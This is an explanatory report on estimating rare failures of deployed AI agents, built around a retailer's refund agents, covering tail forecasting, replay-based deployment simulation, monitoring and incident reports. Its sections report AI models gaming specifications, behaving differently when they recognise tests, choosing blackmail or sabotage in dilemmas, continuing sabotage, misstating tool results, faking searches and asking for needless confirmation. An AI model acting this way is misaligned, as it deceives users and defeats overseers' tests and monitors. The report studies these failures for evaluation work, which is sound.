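The retailer tolerates no more than two leaked home addresses in 90 days. If none of its 5,000 test requests led to a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.06%. At 100,000 requests a day, that limit would allow 5,400 leaks among the nine million requests handled in 90 days. Just to bring the expected number at the upper limit down to two, the retailer would need about 13.5 million tests without a leak. By the same rule, the 30-day trial provided little information about fleet-wide failures, because 30 days without one leave an upper limit of about 10% a day.

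The rule also assumes the tests are independent. If the 5,000 requests are really 500 situations with ten near-copies of each, the limit is closer to 3/500, or 0.6%.

### Rare inputs carry much of the risk

A failure rate is an average over inputs, and some inputs can be far more likely to cause a failure than others. Suppose the refund agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaking an address on 999 of every 1,000 requests, and a one-in-1,000 chance on the remaining one. The average is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from that one request. A test with 1,000 requests would probably include a request of this kind, but the agent would almost certainly answer it safely, and the tester would record a pass.

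Jones and colleagues recover some of this lost information by sampling each input many times or by reading the model's own token probabilities. Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed input produces a given behaviour when the model answers it once:

p(x) = P(output shows the behaviour | input x).

An input that never caused a failure in testing can still have a measurable p(x), and the highest values indicate how close the model is to failing. Jones and colleagues use p(x) to define three kinds of deployment risk. The worst-query risk is the largest p(x) among n inputs. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose p(x) exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n inputs once. It is given by the survival formula, with each input's p(x) replacing each day's hazard.

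Aggregate risk can be high even when no single input looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Forecasting the worst inputs

A test with 1,000 inputs is very unlikely to include the worst input in a million. Suppose only one input in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or higher, so that Q(100) marks the top 1% of inputs and Q(1,000) the top 0.1%. A test with 1,000 inputs gives estimates of both, and Jones and colleagues extrapolate from them to predict Q(100,000) or Q(1,000,000).

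Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the small values. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three families of distribution. If the family is the one known as Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above ψ is close to a straight line for high scores:

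ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit the line ln(share) = a × score + b to the ten highest test scores, where the share is the fraction of inputs that exceed a given score. Setting the share to 1/n gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one input in n exceeds, and they convert that score back to a probability.

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs therefore divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the retailer finds that the top 1% of requests have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. −ln p then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Continuing the pattern gives about 5% for the worst request in 10,000, 13% for the worst in 100,000 and 26% for the worst in a million. The retailer would expect that last request to make the agent leak an address about one time in four, even though it never saw a leak.

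In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used small subsets of these questions to forecast the risk from the worst question in much larger subsets. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Across all the test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which implies that the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so concentrating on the tail clearly helped. But a fit to ten points depends heavily on which inputs happened to be in the test.

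The method also worked on less hostile inputs. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business might give an AI assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. The researchers acknowledge that choosing an answer from a list may not reflect what a model does when it acts.

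These forecasts assume that test inputs and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments, because the same model wrote both sets from the same prompt. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they point out that real adversaries may adapt to the model. If the retailer fits the curve to last year's customers, it can forecast the worst request that a million more such customers would send. That forecast does not cover organised fraudsters, whose requests have a different tail. The deployments in the study were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of requests extends the line well beyond the range that anyone has checked.

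### Rare outputs from familiar inputs

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can calculate that in a single pass. This is a rough proxy, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues instead estimate the chance of any harmful answer.

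To show how much a single answer can miss, they first put 313 harmful questions to five open models, without trying to get round the models' training. For each question, they took one answer in which the model always chose its most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table gives the share of questions with at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
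| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one answer but end up ten points apart.

Another language model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes can affect the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of questions would have at least one answer labeled "harmful" even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge errs much less often than that, at least on that model's answers, but some of the 74% could still be false alarms.

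Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated p(x) = average over sampled answers of h · P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of the altered copy's answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples, the tester sees about 100 harmful answers from the altered copy, but would most likely see none from the original. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

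The method requires access to the model's weights, which a retailer renting a commercial model does not have. It can also miss kinds of failure that the altered copy seldom produces. The 10,000-sample checks cannot confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a million.

Angell and colleagues then used a set of 7,725 questions, made up of 25 rewordings each of 309 originals. They used estimates from 30% of the set to predict the worst risk in the other 70%. The predictions were close, which is encouraging, but if the split was random across rewordings, as the description suggests, most of the questions in the 70% were new versions of ones already measured.

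### Users, attackers and agents search

Random sampling finds an input about as often as it occurs in the sampled traffic. But people who want something from the system try a request, see what happens, and then try a better one.

Suppose one ordinary request in ten million has an odd combination of features that makes the refund agent pay without checking. A random test of 5,000 requests has a 0.05% chance of including one. But if a fraud ring discovers the combination and uses it in 1,000 of the retailer's 100,000 daily requests, the rate rises to one in 100. The test then no longer reflects the agent's traffic, even though the agent has not changed.

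An attacker can succeed with an input that rarely works by submitting it many times. If a claim has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, someone who submits it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on details outside the model, such as whether the retailer blocks an account after several refusals.

Honest users also search for wordings that work, since a customer whose request the agent misunderstands will rephrase it. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more effective, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the chance rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the rewording, out of 25, most likely to get a harmful answer. A tester who tried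 only the original wording would almost certainly have missed the problem.

A system's own search can make rare failures likely. Suppose an agent considers 100 plans for completing a task, and each has an independent 1% chance of exploiting a loophole in how the task is scored. There is a 63% chance that at least one plan exploits a loophole, and the agent will choose such a plan if loopholes earn the highest scores. A test of randomly chosen plans would find loopholes exploited in only about 1% of them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit such loopholes more when they reason for longer, with large differences between models. This finding fits the example, though a weak relationship could have other explanations.

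### Models can recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose the refund agent pays 2% of suspicious claims in ordinary use but none when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of the test cases. The measured rate will be 0.2%, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. A larger test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

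Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked up to five questions about each one's origin. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. The study went up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

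The scores depend partly on the materials. Every model rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings of the real ones. More importantly, a model that can answer the question when asked may never consider it otherwise. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, provided the models answered honestly, and they did not measure whether awareness affects behavior.

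Developers usually look for unprompted awareness of being tested by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this can miss a great deal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Some of that signal may reflect the style of benchmark questions rather than a belief about being tested, which would also explain why it predicted those mentions so poorly.

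*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, shows that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention testing. The researchers trained models to add a harmless kind of annotation to computer code more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still added the annotations more often in tests, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models, the experiment shows that unspoken test awareness is possible but not how common it is. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example outside such experiments of test-aware behaviour that left no trace in a model's reasoning.

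### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to take misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card that describes a similar experiment on a newer model. Suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing other such representations, or random ones as a control, had much smaller effects. Even with the increase, the newer model misbehaved less than Sonnet 4.5 did normally.

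*Value Leakage* (2026) studied models whose own values quietly bias their answers. When the researchers added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell sharply. They concluded that awareness of being tested had probably not shaped their original results, because the note would have had little effect if the models had already suspected a test. The drop also shows that these models behave better when they know they are being tested.

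*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or deleting remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which similar edits did change how often models acted covertly.

Part of this disagreement probably arises because the researchers changed different things. The annotation experiment showed that deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning does not necessarily remove the recognition behind it. Suppressing an internal representation or telling the model outright may affect that recognition more. The models and tasks also differed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were only weakly correlated, so a low score on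 one measure is weak evidence about the others. It also found that recognising a test had a measurable effect on safety.

Tests can also overstate risk. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may comply more readily with a harmful request because no real consequences seem to follow. For example, a refund agent might pay an absurd claim in a test because it assumes the money is not real. The effect also appears to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the request as a test of its abilities than when it described it as a test of its limits.

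Models often recognise that they are being tested, and this sometimes changes their behaviour substantially, but nobody can yet predict the size or direction of the change for a new model. The evidence therefore doesn't justify dismissing safety tests or correcting their results by a fixed factor. Replaying real conversations, which look less like tests, can partly address the problem.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

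A test score can improve because the system has improved, or because its developers trained it on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of improvement at Anthropic. They tested Claude on fictional dilemmas in which it could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned option 22% of the time.

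The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI had behaved well, but this reduced the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%, so the problem looked almost solved judging by the test score.

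But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Their main example outside the experiments is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive that training.

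A different data set, made up of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, did better on both measures. The AI had no dilemma of its own and took no actions, so the conversations were quite unlike the test. The model did as well on the test with 3 million tokens of this data as with 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it had the best overall result in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer against Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate rose to 19%.

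These results come from one company, mostly from its small and medium-sized models, and the audits cover a limited range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that none of their tests detect. Still, the comparison shows why a score changes its meaning after training. The 22% score came from a sample of the model's behaviour under temptation, but the 1% score mainly showed how the model behaved in dilemmas like those it had practised. OpenAI had a related problem with its GPT-4o update, when it used users' approval as both a training reward and part of the test.

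Fixed tests make this easy to do, even by accident. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 89% use a fixed dataset. If the retailer split its 5,000 requests randomly, training its agents on one half and testing them on the other, near-copies of the same claims would appear in both halves. The retailer would learn more by excluding a whole category from training, such as claims for goods damaged in transit, and testing on that category.

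### What adversarial tests add

An adversarial test uses inputs that testers searched for or selected because they tend to cause failure. This addresses the main weakness of random sampling by concentrating effort where failures are likely. The British government's AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage of research in any of the models it tested, so this ordinary test could not distinguish between them. It then gave the models work in which sabotage was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

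However, the 7% applies only when a model is already partway through an act of sabotage. The test does not measure how often that happens, so the 7% is not a rate of sabotage in use. Jones and colleagues note that, in general, a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. A search can also miss common failures if it covers the wrong kinds of input or stops too early.

Adversarial inputs may also be unrealistic. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated their dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In one scenario, the model misbehaved much more when the AI character had a name other than Claude. Some of the original 22% may therefore reflect how models continue stories, and an agent handling routine refund claims might never behave that way. But an agent can encounter strange and dramatic text in real use, especially if someone supplies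 it deliberately.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower limit on deployment risk, to allow for what the benchmark leaves out. This is sensible for an ordinary test but not for a set of hostile prompts, where failures may be much more frequent than in normal traffic. Their other recommendation, to weight failure rates by how common each kind of input is in real use, is better for hostile prompts. They show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in risk after this weighting.

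For the refund agents, the weighting is simple. If a is the share of requests that are hostile,

overall failure rate = (1 − a) · r_ordinary + a · r_hostile.

Suppose the 5,000 ordinary requests show that r_ordinary is below 0.06%, and the agents leak an address in 30% of adversarial tests. If one request in 100,000 is hostile, hostile requests add 0.0003 percentage points to the overall leak rate. At 1%, they add 0.3 points, five times the limit for ordinary requests. They add as much as that limit when about one request in 500 is hostile. The 30% figure is only a stand-in for r_hostile, because real attackers would repeat whichever requests worked.

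Which test the retailer needs depends on the claim it wants to make. A test on representative ordinary inputs can support a claim that the average failure rate is below some limit, if the traffic stays the same, the agents do not behave differently in tests, and nobody has trained them on similar cases. It cannot support a claim that the agents never leak an address. A single successful attack refutes that claim and shows engineers what to fix. But an adversarial test that finds no failures shows only that those testers found none with the time and methods they had. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known, predefined risks, so a clean result on most of them gives little information about failures nobody has thought of.

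Tail forecasts can estimate the risk of failures that no test has yet produced, but only when the new inputs are of the same kind as those already sampled. None of these methods measures a, the hostile share of requests. The retailer has to estimate it from live traffic and keep updating the estimate, because the share will grow once fraudsters learn that their claims succeed.

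## Forecasting failures before release and checking them afterwards

Old conversations make good test material. They come from real use, so they look realistic, and they contain roughly the mix of requests that users will send next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) explains how OpenAI uses them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, a method the paper calls deployment simulation.

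### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
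4. The team adds any new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions for the AI graders that look for each one. The share of replies that the graders flag is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The team has to finalize the instructions in advance, because anyone who could redefine "deceiving the user" afterwards could make almost any forecast look accurate.

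r(X → Y) is the share of replies that show a given behaviour when the new model X answers conversations that users had with the old model Y. It is the forecast of r(X), the share after X's release.

The retailer could do the same before it updates its refund agents. It could take 100,000 customer messages from last month, have the updated agent answer each one, and count the replies that promise a wrongful payment. If it finds 12, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. Even if the replay is perfectly realistic, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6 and 21 per 100,000 because of chance alone.

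### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty.

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Nine kinds of harmful content across three model changes gave 27 cases, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7. Three of its six misses were ties, because the prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models and so gave no prediction. Without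 those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
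| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treated as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive because it was within 5% even though the rate tripled. The worst failure is in the last row, "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was for a fall from the old model's rate, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

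Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better than simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues had chosen their scoring rule beforehand:

score = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of replies, out of N, that showed the behaviour. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation scored better on 11 behaviours and worse on 9, and its average was slightly worse.

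Frequent behaviours dominate this average. The 2.5-fold miss on false statements carried a larger penalty than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. That penalty slightly outweighed the gain on tool results, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The rule also doesn't account for harm, so a retailer using it would probably want to weight each behaviour by severity.

The simulation's forecasts were closer to the actual rates than the old rates were for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When a rate changes little, the old rate is already close to the new one and is hard to improve on, but nobody knows before release which rates will change little.

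The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results above come from the second set. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing against, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

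### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use or because users' messages have changed. After release, the team can separate the two by replaying the new model on its own real conversations, which gives r(X → X). The total error is then a product:

r(X) / r(X → Y) = [r(X) / r(X → X)] · [r(X → X) / r(X → Y)].

The first factor measures how inaccurate the replay was, and the second measures how much the inputs had changed. Suppose the retailer forecast 10 wrongful payments per 100,000 requests and observed 40. If replaying the agent on the new requests gives 32, the replay underestimated the rate by a factor of 1.25, and the change in requests raised it by a factor of 3.2. Because the change in requests had the larger effect, the retailer should investigate what changed among its customers rather than its test software.

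OpenAI's largest errors had the opposite cause, an imperfect replay. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, but ChatGPT's traffic probably changes less between two releases than a retailer's does when it opens in a new country.

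Rates of misbehaviour also changed from week to week for the same model. For a typical behaviour, these changes were larger than the difference between one model and the next, though edits to the system prompt may explain part of them. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Whether replays look like tests

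Replays mostly lack the cues that lead models to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify, in separate calls, whether transcripts of its own work came from a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test. The model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of the tests for scheming.

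A commenter on the forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests a reason replays scored even lower than real use. Models sometimes treat a tool error or an unexpected file change as a sign of a test, and replays without realistic tools may contain fewer of these events. If so, the lower score reflects a lack of realism and is not an advantage of replays.

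### Agents that use tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return. The retailer cannot let an untested agent call the real payment service during a replay, because the agent might pay out real money. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex.

The second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, responses from other sessions and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them; random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated responses, so a different judge might detect flaws that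 this one missed.

### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

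Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on dishonesty and similar behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. An independent researcher could therefore roughly compare models from several companies. But WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

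### What a replay leaves out

Each replay covers a single reply. In OpenAI's early experiments, replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but a refund agent's customers react to what it does. A fraudster whose claim is refused will try another wording, and a single-reply replay does not capture that second attempt.

The conversations also came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, temporary chats and anything with an attached file. A retailer that filtered its refund claims the same way would lose every claim with an attached receipt, including the forged ones. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked.

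The audit's only success in finding new misbehaviour was retrospective. It would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the team found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. The team assumed the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, so it could reliably detect only behaviours with a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. A new behaviour with a rate of 1 per 100,000 could go undetected and still occur 1,000 times in 100 million replies.

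Very rare failures will usually not appear in a replay. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs could help, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

For the working definition of robustness, the most serious omission is coincidence, because a forecast rate does not show whether the failures happen together.

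### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the retailer updates 10 of its 1,000 agents, then 100, then the rest. A fault that costs €500 per agent before staff repair it would cost €5,000 in the first stage, compared with €500,000 if the retailer had updated every agent at once.

Each stage lasts as long as it takes to gather the evidence needed. At 100 requests per agent per day, ten agents handle 3,000 requests in three days. If none of those requests leads to a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. With 100 agents, three days without a failure lower that bound to 0.01%.

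The old and new versions should run side by side, with each request assigned at random. If organised fraud increases during the trial, both versions face it, so any difference between them comes from the update. This separates an internal shift from an environmental one, which comparing this week with last week cannot do.

Some failures will pass through every stage of the rollout. If a rare condition triggers a fleet-wide fault on one day in 1,000, a six-day rollout has only a 0.6% chance of including such a day. Losses from forged receipts appear 60 days later, after the rollout has finished. Other failures occur only when the whole fleet is running. Ten agents that hand odd claims to staff will never overload the review desk, just as a few hesitant robotaxis would not have blocked San Francisco's streets. The retailer can reduce the risk of overload by simulating a full day's load on the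 desk before the final stage.

### What monitoring has to record

After release, the retailer can estimate the quantities in the working definition only if its logs contain enough detail:

| Record | Details | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Requests handled and hours in service, including uneventful ones | Turns counts into rates |
| Version | Weights, instructions, memory, serving software and hardware | Links a change in failures to an internal shift |
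| Severity | Money lost, people affected and type of harm | Gives the harm per hour, h(t) |
| Duration | When the failure began, when staff noticed and stopped it, and when the harm ended | Gives the integrated injury and the delay in detection |
| Coincidence | Which copies failed at the same time, and the cause | Separates isolated failures from correlated ones |

The retailer can estimate coincidence from daily counts by solving the earlier variance formula for ρ, the correlation between two copies. If M is the average number of failing copies per day and V is the variance of that number, then for rare failures among n copies

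ρ ≈ (V/M − 1) / (n − 1).

The estimate covers only causes that have already struck. A shared flaw that has not yet shown itself adds nothing to V.

Logs also omit failures that nobody noticed. Suppose an automated monitor catches 50 wrongful payments among 100,000 requests. Staff then check 2,000 of the other requests at random and find 4 more, which suggests that the monitor missed about 200 in total and caught only a fifth of all wrongful payments. Because staff found so few, the number missed could be anywhere from about 55 to 510. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

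Few organisations seem able to keep such complete records. NIST held three workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), and the researchers also reviewed 87 papers. One workshop participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others asked for agreed baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review.

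Many of their complaints concern the records in the table. Developers often do not know how people use their models unless a customer tells them, and employers cannot see staff using AI tools on personal accounts, so exposure is uncertain. Suppliers release new versions faster than customers can adapt their monitoring. Severity is hard to judge because the correct answers needed to check the system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. When a system runs on many machines, engineers struggle to combine the logs, so they can easily miss that several parts failed together.

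More detailed logs can expose users' private information, and even with better logs, companies would have little incentive to report their own incidents. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common each problem is, but some of the complaints came from people who would have to do the monitoring.

### False alarms and delay

Drift detection means watching a stream of measurements for signs that a system or its surroundings have changed. Any detector sensitive enough to react quickly will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

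Suppose the refund agents normally mishandle 5% of requests. Each day staff check 400 random requests, and an alarm sounds if the error rate in that sample exceeds a threshold. The binomial distribution gives the following averages:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms if nothing changes | Delay if errors rise to 8% | Delay if errors rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | One every 33 days | 1.4 days | 6 days |
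| Above 8% | One every 9 months | 2.2 days | 24 days |
| Above 9% | One every 9.5 years | 5 days | 5 months |

At 100,000 requests a day, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% means 3,000 extra mistakes a day. The strictest threshold almost eliminates false alarms but allows about 15,000 extra mistakes before raising an alarm, compared with about 4,000 for the most sensitive one. If a false alarm takes up an engineer's morning, the sensitive threshold is clearly better, but if each alarm shuts down all 1,000 agents, the retailer might prefer the middle threshold.

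Using more than one day's data improves the trade-off for small changes. In a cumulative-sum chart, the retailer adds up each day's excess over a reference level and never lets the total fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 5.5),

where xₜ is the day's error rate in percent. An alarm when C exceeds 4.5 produces about as many false alarms as the 8% threshold, but it detects a rise to 6% in about 9 days instead of 24. It can do so because many slightly bad days add up, while chance fluctuations mostly cancel.

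The more measurements the retailer watches, the more false alarms it gets. If it watches twenty independent measurements and each gives a false alarm every nine months, it gets one about every two weeks. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore the real ones too.

These calculations assume that staff know the right answer on the same day. If fraud takes 60 days to appear in the accounts, the delay is 60 days plus any delay the chart adds. In the meantime, the retailer can monitor the requests themselves, for instance the share that mention a new shop or use an unfamiliar receipt format. This gives an earlier warning, but many changes in requests are harmless, and a new refund policy can make old answers wrong without changing the requests.

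### Incident reports

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving agents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total had reached 19, with most of the incidents dating from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the latest incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

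Reports like these establish that a type of failure can happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and they can show how long it went unnoticed. They are a poor guide to how often it happens. The expected number of reports is

reports = E · r · d · q,

where E is the exposure, r is the failure rate, d is the chance that somebody notices a failure and q is the chance that they report it. OpenAI also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues in September, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, note. That process should raise q, so the number of reports could grow even if the agents' behaviour improved. A company that published nothing would look perfect.

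Late discovery can also make incidents appear to decline when they haven't. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and investigators find two of them within a month and nine within six months. They will have counted two incidents for the latest month and nine for the month six months earlier, even though the same number happened in both. The concentration of OpenAI's cases in May and June is therefore weak evidence that its agents behaved better afterwards.

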